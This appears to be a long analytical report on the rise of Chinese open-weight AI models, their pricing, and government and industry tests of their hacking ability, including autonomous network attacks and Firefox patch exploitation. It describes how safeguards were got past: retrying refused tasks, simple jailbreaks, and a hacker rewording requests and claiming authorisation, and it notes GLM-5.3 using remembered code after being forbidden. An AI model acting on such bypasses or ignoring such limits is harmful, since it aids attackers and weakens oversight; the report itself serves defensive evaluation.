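The last column shows what the testing firm Artificial Analysis would pay, at list prices, to run each model through its full set of tests. This accounts for models using different numbers of tokens for the same job. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on the tests, against a median of 63 million for other models. As a result, Fable 5's prices are 3.3 times Kimi K3's, but its cost for finished work is only 2.3 times as high. GLM-5.2 keeps its full price advantage. Grok 4.5, a closed American model from xAI, cost less to test than GLM-5.2, so a customer who only wants low costs doesn't strictly need open weights.

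Open weights help keep prices low. The owner of a closed model sets its price, but any inference host can offer an open-weight model, and Taboga notes that competition among hosts then ties the price to the cost of renting the chips.

The same arithmetic shows how open-weight models can account for most of the tokens but little of the spending. Suppose the company sends three-quarters of its billion tokens to GLM-5.2 and keeps Fable 5 for the hardest quarter. It pays about $1,191 for GLM-5.2 and $3,125 for Fable 5, which cuts its total bill by about two-thirds. GLM-5.2 gets 75 percent of the tokens but 28 percent of the spending. Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash went on sale in August at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If the company uses it in place of GLM-5.2, the open-weight share of spending falls to 4 percent.

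Open-weight models accounted for 29 percent of tokens on Vercel's gateway in June but less than 4 percent of spending. Nagle and Yue found that closed models had close to 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025 and nearly 96 percent of the revenue. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own income per token has fallen by about 60 percent since March, as traffic shifted to cheap Chinese models.

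Few large customers pay exactly these prices. Providers give discounts for caching (reusing text the model has already processed), which greatly lowers the bill for an AI agent that rereads the same code all day. List prices have also changed since July. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent and that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. A customer who can accept Opus 5 in place of Fable 5 would halve the $12,500 bill without changing supplier.

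### Companies that switched

The clearest case is Lindy, an American AI start-up that moved all its Claude requests to DeepSeek in June. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told CNBC that you could see the cost curve "crash to the ground", and expected the company to save millions of dollars within months. A larger example is the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose chief executive, Brian Armstrong, says that heavy use of GLM and Kimi models halved its AI costs, according to *成本低性能優…中AI模型快速滲透美企 Token占比最高46%*, an article in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The Information, also relying on the company's own account, reported a more modest result, with Coinbase keeping its bill flat.

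In Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), founder Eugene Cheah compares the choice to one between a Ferrari and "a Honda at scale that works". He says many companies are content to stay one generation behind the frontier, and that the gap matters less to them as it shrinks.

Big firms are more guarded. Press reports name Airbnb, DoorDash and Siemens as adopters of Chinese AI tools, but Cheng notes that Airbnb told CNBC its AI work "primarily runs on U.S.-native models" and called its use of Chinese open-weight models "limited". The claim that Airbnb uses Chinese models is accurate, but it could easily lead readers to greatly overestimate how much Airbnb uses them.

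Other large companies have tried to spend less on AI, though not necessarily by switching to Chinese models. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta have capped employees' AI use or steered them to cheaper models. At the time, AI suppliers were moving from flat subscriptions to charging by the token, so customers could see for the first time what each tool cost.

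### Price, capability or fear of another order

The June order cannot have started the shift, because every estimate of when Chinese models took the lead falls before 12 June. By then, US companies had been sending Chinese models more than 30 percent of their tokens for four months. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) puts Chinese developers at 52 percent of the tokens on leading models in mid-April, up from 15 percent a year earlier. The order might still have sped up the shift. AI Central's newsletter article *The Undercut* says that US firms' use of Chinese models "surged during the blackout", but it gives no weekly figures to support this.

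The best evidence in its favour comes from OpenRouter. World Journal reports that Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June, twice as many as in late May. The whole platform grew by about 30 percent a month on average over the year, so doubling in a month was fast. But about half of that month had passed before Lutnick sent his letter. JDN credits DeepSeek V4, released in late April, with making its developer the most used on the platform from June. GLM-5.2 also came out the day after the order. Vercel's Harpreet Arora told CNBC that daily traffic to GLM-5.2 grew about 27-fold in its first full week. Some customers may well have switched because they had just lost Fable 5. Others presumably came because GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known test of agents at about a fifth of the price.

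Vercel's figures allow a cleaner comparison. Open-weight models had 29 percent of its gateway's tokens in June. On 24 June, twelve days into the shutdown, their share was 28.4 percent, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). If customers had rushed to open-weight models after the order, that figure should have been well above the monthly average. The share then climbed to 62 percent by 22 August, seven weeks after Fable 5 returned. A single day's figure is noisy, and customers can take weeks to react. Still, the large rise came when a strong new open-weight model, Kimi K3, was available, and Vercel found that K3's traffic was mostly new demand, with little taken from older Kimi models.

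Price is the obvious alternative explanation, but Chinese models were already cheap before the move. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's o1-preview cost about 27 times as much, at $15 and $60. That gap was far wider than the one between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 in July 2026, yet US companies sent Chinese models only 4.5 percent of their tokens in the first half of 2025.

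By 2026, the cheap models could do more of the work that companies wanted done, especially programming. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that they were six to nine months behind the best American models, which is close enough for many jobs. Bills had also grown, which made an 80 percent discount harder to ignore. The average request on OpenRouter became about four times longer between early 2024 and late 2025, largely because programmers were giving models whole codebases to read.

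Economists disagree about how much a lower price increases a model's use. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models on OpenRouter priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate a short-run elasticity just above one, which means that a 10 percent price cut brings slightly more than 10 percent more use. The second estimate is the better guide here because Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, which hides much of the effect of price.

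Customers do pay for quality when they need it. Kimi K3 costs more than twice as much as GLM-5.2, yet it helped raise the open-weight share of spending on Vercel's gateway to 8.6 percent in July, more than double the June figure. DeepSeek's traffic kept growing in the autumn even though the company had raised the prices of its flagship models in August, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. This growth is limited evidence that customers will pay for quality, because it was in V4.1 Flash, and if the August increase did not cover the Flash line, customers were staying with the cheap product.

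Free offers explain little of the Chinese models' share of OpenRouter traffic. JDN calculates that free Chinese models make up about 10 percent of the platform's traffic. Without them, the Chinese share in July would still have been above 60 percent. Free offers also tend to produce a different pattern, in which usage rises and then falls. xAI temporarily offered one of its programming models for free in 2025, and JDN ranks the company first from September to November of that year and outside the top five after that.

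Customers moved to the models with the best performance for the money, which happened to be Chinese. If they had been leaving American models for fear that Washington would suddenly cut off access, some should have gone to Mistral, the French open-weight developer. But Mistral handled about 0.6 percent of OpenRouter's tokens over the year and never reached a monthly top five. Mistral's models are weaker, so the comparison is imperfect, but a customer worried mainly about a cut-off would have accepted some loss of quality.

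Usage data from OpenRouter and Vercel may miss the companies most afraid of another order from Washington, because their safest response is to download a model and run it privately. The data can show that price and capability led customers who rent models to switch, but not how many others keep a copy of the weights on their own machines in case there is another order.

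## Government cyber tests of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

Chinese models took over much of OpenRouter's traffic in 2026 largely because they had become good at programming, which also helps with hacking. In July 2026, British and American government testers published tests of these models' hacking ability. The best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier, cost much less to run, and rarely refused to help. Kimi K3, the newest and strongest of the three, still fell far short of the leading American models.

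Testers state the gap between open-weight and closed models in months because defenders can treat it as a deadline. If open-weight models will match today's closed models next spring, an organisation with access to the closed models has until then to find and fix its weak points. AISI calls this "preparation time".

### Seventy tasks and a simulated company network

AISI, which has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight hacking model when it was released. It gave them two kinds of test. "Narrow" tasks test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. "Cyber ranges" are simulated computer networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

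The comparison used 70 narrow tasks, which AISI grades by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit a "technical non-expert" such as a data analyst, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with at least ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score was its average success rate. Because 43 of the 70 tasks are in the two lower levels, a model could get a respectable average without solving any expert tasks, so the results for each level matter more than the average.

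The main range, called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The intruder starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps completed. Each step depends on the one before, so a model that gets stuck on step 12 scores 11 even if it could have completed later steps.

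### Results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out in February 2026, four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so V4-Pro was slightly more than five months behind.

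Both models did worse on the simulated network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro finished below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was never at the frontier of hacking skill. V4-Pro therefore trails the frontier by more than seven months on this test, and AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.

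AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because there are only a few ranges and it is hard to tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may have the skill but lose track of a long plan.

In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The gap therefore narrowed even though closed models improved rapidly up to February 2026. AISI warns against extending that trend because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen in April, and no open-weight model had yet matched them.

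CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also finds GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. One test used 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent, against 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 66 percent for Mythos Preview and 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

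### Kimi K3, four days before the weights were due

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated on 12 August. They ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. The assessment gave defenders a few days' warning before the weights were due, and it added official figures to the US dispute over restricting Chinese open-weight models.

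The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark awards credit for 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses on the target (arbitrary code execution). Because the patch shows where the flaw is, ExploitBench measures how well a model exploits known flaws and provides little evidence of how well it finds new ones.

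Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The Decoder reports an average of 76.2 percent for the leading US models. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the highest level, on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. K3's 32 percent came from partial progress, which can still help a skilled person finish the exploit by hand.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

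K3 succeeded in one run of ten, which gives a standard 95 percent interval from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Its true success rate could therefore be almost zero or close to GPT-5.5's three in ten. K3's average of 17 steps is stronger evidence that it improved on GLM-5.2, because the average draws on all ten runs.

The security company Irregular found the same pattern when it ran K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model with a confirmed success on Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, while GLM-5.2 had none. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on them. But K3 had no confirmed success in Irregular's hardest suite, which requires finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with hacking knowledge than with staying on course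 through a long operation.

The finding that K3 never reached full code execution soon became much less reassuring, because Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic has a stake in the result, since it competes with Z.ai and has argued for limits on such models. CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity to date.

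### What an attack costs

AISI also compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. To keep the comparison fair, it used only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

A full run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus therefore cost about 1.8 times as much as GLM-5.2 and 71 times as much as V4-Pro. V4-Pro was so much cheaper because of DeepSeek's prices, which rose for the flagship models in August, so a repeat of the test would probably show a smaller difference.

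These figures cover tasks that the open-weight models could already do reliably. On harder tasks, an attacker also has to pay for failed runs. A V4-Pro run cost $1.19 but stopped well short of the goal, and more runs don't help if the model never gets past a certain step. Kimi K3 did reach the end, and its list price in July was 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's. If a K3 run cost 60 percent of AISI's $85, the ten runs that produced one complete attack would cost about $510. AISI estimated that a human expert would spend 20 hours on the same network. An attacker can count on ten tries only if nobody is monitoring the network, because in a defended network the first failure might raise the alarm.

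Later tests on real software had costs of the same order, which an individual criminal could afford. According to Kumari, Anthropic's researchers used the small GLM-5.3-Flash to combine two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. That took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put the cost of using GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into exploits at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

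Those prices assume that the attacker rents the model from a host, which could close the account. Running Kimi K3 privately would take about 2.8 terabytes of memory, at one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. An attacker who does this would therefore pay much more than the list price, unless the attacker hijacks someone else's machines.

### Safeguards that rarely got in the way

AISI's testers met few refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network.

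CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused during CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which allowed up to 300 messages each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, also found no refusals on its offensive hacking tasks.

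These results are compatible because GLM-5.2 reacts to a stated bad purpose, and an attacker can request a technical task without stating one. A penetration tester hired by a company to attack its systems asks for the same work as a criminal hacker. CAISI adds that anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals, so CAISI's tests show the minimum help a misuser could get.

CAISI and AISI tested the closed US models without their usual filters, to measure the most the models could do. This is the correct way to compare capability, and it suits a government that worries about stolen weights or insiders. It is less useful for predicting what an ordinary criminal would choose, because ordinary customers can only buy GPT-5.5 with its filters. For such a criminal, the most useful hacking model on the market may already be an open-weight one, even if it is months behind the closed models.

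Anthropic tested this point in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic had the advantage of testing its own product, and closed models' filters can fail too. Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's filters in June, although Anthropic later repaired them.

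### Turning scores into months

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. CAISI gives GLM-5.2's release date as 16 June 2026. Opus 4.6, its match on the narrow tasks, came out on 5 February 2026, 131 days (4.3 months) earlier. Opus 4.5, its match on the network, came out on 24 November 2025, 204 days (6.7 months) earlier. The "four to seven months" in AISI's headline therefore combines results from two different tests and is not a margin of error around a single figure.

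It is harder when the tester wants one figure from many benchmarks. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. Give a model the ability θ and a task the difficulty δ. The model then solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. CAISI scales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent. It plots each model's ability against its release date and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between an open-weight model and the line of closed frontier models.

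The method can compare models that haven't taken exactly the same tests, but it also makes estimates based on little evidence look as reliable as those based on more. Kimi K3's place on the scale depends on ExploitBench alone, while CAISI placed the other models using more tasks from several areas of hacking, so K3's error bars are wider.

### Why the estimates differ

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking and in general ability, measured by a mix of tests in mathematics, science, programming and similar subjects. Epoch AI keeps an index of each. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry (2026) found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. On general ability, Epoch AI calculated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January.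 Its earlier calculation, with GPT-5 at the frontier, gave three months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated from 291 tasks that open models are 5.7 months behind closed ones in hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Ten security professionals helped it judge how long tasks take humans. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the earliest-match method to a general index from Artificial Analysis and matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older.

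| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, narrow tasks | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Hacking | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research | Open models as a group | Hacking | 5.7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
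| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January | General | 4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |

Whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability seems to depend on whose tests one uses. Epoch's two indexes suggest that they are, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show a lag of about four months in hacking and six in general ability. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a CAISI estimate of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking alone, which is two to three months shorter than Epoch's.

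The choice of test is part of the reason. Developers can train a model on the type of question in a public benchmark, and sometimes on the questions themselves, so public benchmarks tend to overstate the ability of models trained this way. The post *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI built. ExploitBench is public, while AISI built "The Last Ones" itself, which may partly explain the longer lag on that network.

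Testers also differ on which closed models to use for comparison. Raschka compares K3.1 Pro with models that anyone can buy. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, so counting it produces a longer lag than waiting for a public model of equal strength. Including developers' unreleased models would lengthen the lag further, but outsiders can rarely test them.

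Measurement error also makes the lag between open and closed models uncertain. In Epoch AI's May table, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and GPT-5.5, from 23 April 2026, scores 158.2. Both scores fall inside K2.6's interval, so on that evidence alone its lag could be anything from zero to more than eight months. The real range would be narrower if, as is presumably the case, some of the uncertainty affects every model's score in the same direction. Averaging over several models, as Epoch does, also reduces the uncertainty. Still, a change from three months to four in such an index is too small to support much of an argument, while the drop AISI reports, from a lag of 6–10 months to one of 4–7 months, is large enough to take seriously.

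### What the tests leave out

The simulated network has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert, and its builders deliberately put a path through it. TechInformed notes that Kimi K3's one complete run does not show how reliably the model could attack real companies. These conditions affect the absolute results much more than the lag between open and closed models, because both face the same network. If closed models were especially good at stealth, the true lag would be longer.

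Token limits lower test results. Lyptus Research measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A patient attacker can use more tokens than a tester does. To check whether this changed its comparison, AISI reran its narrow tasks with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, and GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. Tests with tight budgets thus seem to understate how capable these models are without greatly distorting the gap between them.

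AISI also made little effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, for example by tuning the software that lets them use tools, and says its results probably understate their abilities slightly. An attacker could also train a copy on hacking examples, so the scores are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what the models can do.

Memory can push scores in the opposite direction. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by giving an early clue and sometimes only by confirming what the model had already found. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is already in the weights.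 Irregular saw the same in closed models, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models. Models can't use this shortcut on a company's private software, although most companies also run a great deal of open-source code.

### What the lag buys defenders

A lag of a few months matters because AI hacking ability is growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as open-weight models can if the lag is four months, and about 2.8 times as long if it is seven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, so people with access to the newest closed models probably had a larger advantage by the summer.

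Project Glasswing is the best example of defenders using that advantage. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April, and Fasano and colleagues credit them with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues also write that similarly capable models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, which came out in August and nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. By that measure, the head start lasted about four months, the short end of AISI's range.

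Only organisations with access to the strongest closed models benefit fully from the preparation time. A hospital or small software firm outside Glasswing had no access to Mythos Preview in April and benefited only from repairs that others made. Access can also end suddenly, as it did for Glasswing partners under the June order. Once a capable open-weight model is released, a small firm can use it to search its own code for vulnerabilities, so publication helps some defenders at the same time as attackers.

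After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, release it, and install it on every affected machine, and a published fix can show attackers where to look. The months before open-weight models catch up help defenders only with flaws that are fixed on those machines by then.

The lag does not protect against attackers who jailbreak closed models or use them through stolen accounts. It also does not help against attacks that need no frontier skill, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are already adequate for attacking a poorly defended network. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks and called on organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as an admission that governments can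 no longer keep powerful hacking tools in friendly hands.

A developer can add a little time by staging a model's release. Z.ai added two weeks this way with GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough for a software maker to repair a few urgent flaws if the model's developer reports them, but far too short for companies to replace old systems.

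In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a longtime supporter of open models, describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in the autumn that people were calling "Black October". Lambert takes reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are busy patching. That is a fair reading as long as the teams keep up, but the disclosures also give attackers more flaws to try on anyone who has not yet installed the fixes. AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and also use AI for defence.

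## An open-weight model that turned Firefox security fixes into exploits

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in the open, so attackers can read a security fix in the source code and exploit the flaw before users can install the fix. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases in a row, for about $1,000 each. Closed models had already done similar work. People who run an open-weight model themselves have no provider that could refuse such a request, although the companies that served GLM-5.3 to Epoch AI didn't refuse it.

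### Why a fix reveals the flaw

Mozilla's developers publish security fixes in a public code repository. Mozilla then tests each fix and builds it into a release that users' browsers must download and install. The time between publishing a fix and getting it onto users' machines is called the patch gap. During this time, attackers can read the repaired code while most people still run the faulty version.

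A fix helps a reader find the flaw because it changes the lines that were wrong. If a programmer adds a check that some data fits into the memory set aside for it, a reader learns that the current release lacks that check and roughly what kind of data would cause trouble. Without the fix, someone searching for the flaw would have millions of lines to read.

Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that Mozilla keeps bug reports private until most users have the update. It also holds back its regression tests, which check that an old flaw has not come back, because they can show how to trigger the flaw. But the changed code stays visible, so this secrecy works only if attackers lack the skill or time to spot the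 security fixes among the other changes.

### Epoch AI's experiment

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe a test designed to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each release, they gave GLM-5.3 that version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information public on release day. The model had to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

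Cornelißen reports that the researchers told GLM-5.3 at the start to look for fixes that were not yet in the stable release, then gave it no help during the runs. The model worked out which changes concerned security, chose which flaws to use and decided how to combine them.

It succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, Firefox 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest took about 12.

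In one attempt the model used a fix to gain some control inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it away from the file. It diagnosed crashes and dropped approaches that failed until it had a combination that worked. Against the most recent versions it also needed a second flaw that nobody had published, which it found by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

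The success rate of six out of six is measured per release. The model could choose among many published fixes and needed only one useful starting point per release, so the result doesn't mean that it could exploit every fix. If the six attacks were independent trials, a true success rate as low as 54 percent would still be consistent with the result (0.54^6 ≈ 0.025). The attacks were not independent, because three of the releases were small updates to the other three, and the same unpublished flaw helped with several of them. It is not known whether a similar attack works on Firefox 159.0, but Ament and colleagues expect it to be harder.

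The $1,000 covers only the computing for one successful attack. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, or over $16,000 per release, because it included preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of that work, since an attacker has no need to keep later information away from the model, as the offline environment did. But the criminal would still have to learn how to set the model up, so the first exploit would probably cost well over $1,000 and later ones about $1,000 each.

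The same approach failed against Google Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues say this is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Their example of a stronger model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about to be released and is now the strongest model that anyone can download.

Code remembered from training matters less in Epoch AI's Firefox test than in Irregular's tests, where it helped GLM-5.3. According to Help Net Security, the model kept using remembered code in Irregular's tests even after the researchers had explicitly forbidden it. It matters less in Epoch AI's test because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and the first Firefox version tested came out on 17 September. The model probably knew a lot of Firefox's older code, but it is very unlikely to have memorised most of the fixes.

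### Could a closed model do the same?

Closed models had turned Firefox security fixes into exploits months earlier. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built 8 working exploits without help. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026), the team concentrated on Firefox's JavaScript engine, the usual entry point for attacks on browsers, and on flaws whose fixes were already public in Mozilla's repository. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had reported to Mozilla. The model succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total.

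| Model | Weights | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | Flaws that Anthropic had reported to Mozilla | 2 exploits in several hundred runs, with some browser protections switched off |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected partners only | 18 Firefox patches | 8 exploits |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Everything public on release day | File theft from all 6 releases |

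The two models can't be ranked on these results, because Mythos Preview had to work on a fixed set of patches, including some that may be very hard to exploit, while GLM-5.3 could pick the easiest. Still, the change since Opus 4.6 is large. Anthropic said then that Claude was not yet combining several flaws to escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, and that such combinations are what would cause real harm. Within the year, a model that anyone can download was combining flaws to steal files from an ordinary copy of Firefox.

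Keeping source code secret gives limited protection. Microsoft distributes Windows patches as compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code, yet Mythos Preview turned 8 of 21 patches into exploits that gave full control of the machine. SecurityWeek reports that the model finished all eight within 18 hours, while a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90 percent of the devices in a managed fleet. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on compiled patches, but they expect the threat to grow as these models improve.

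### Would a provider have stopped it?

No safeguard at any of the companies that served GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, interrupted Epoch AI's work. The researchers described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. Any of these companies could have closed the account, so the experiment shows hosts failing to use their controls as well as the effect of publishing the weights.

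Closed providers have also missed attackers who used the same excuse. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS obtained a copy of the hacker's working folder. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker got past the objection by wording the request less aggressively and insisting that the target had authorised the work. Uren concludes that no filter can separate criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent.

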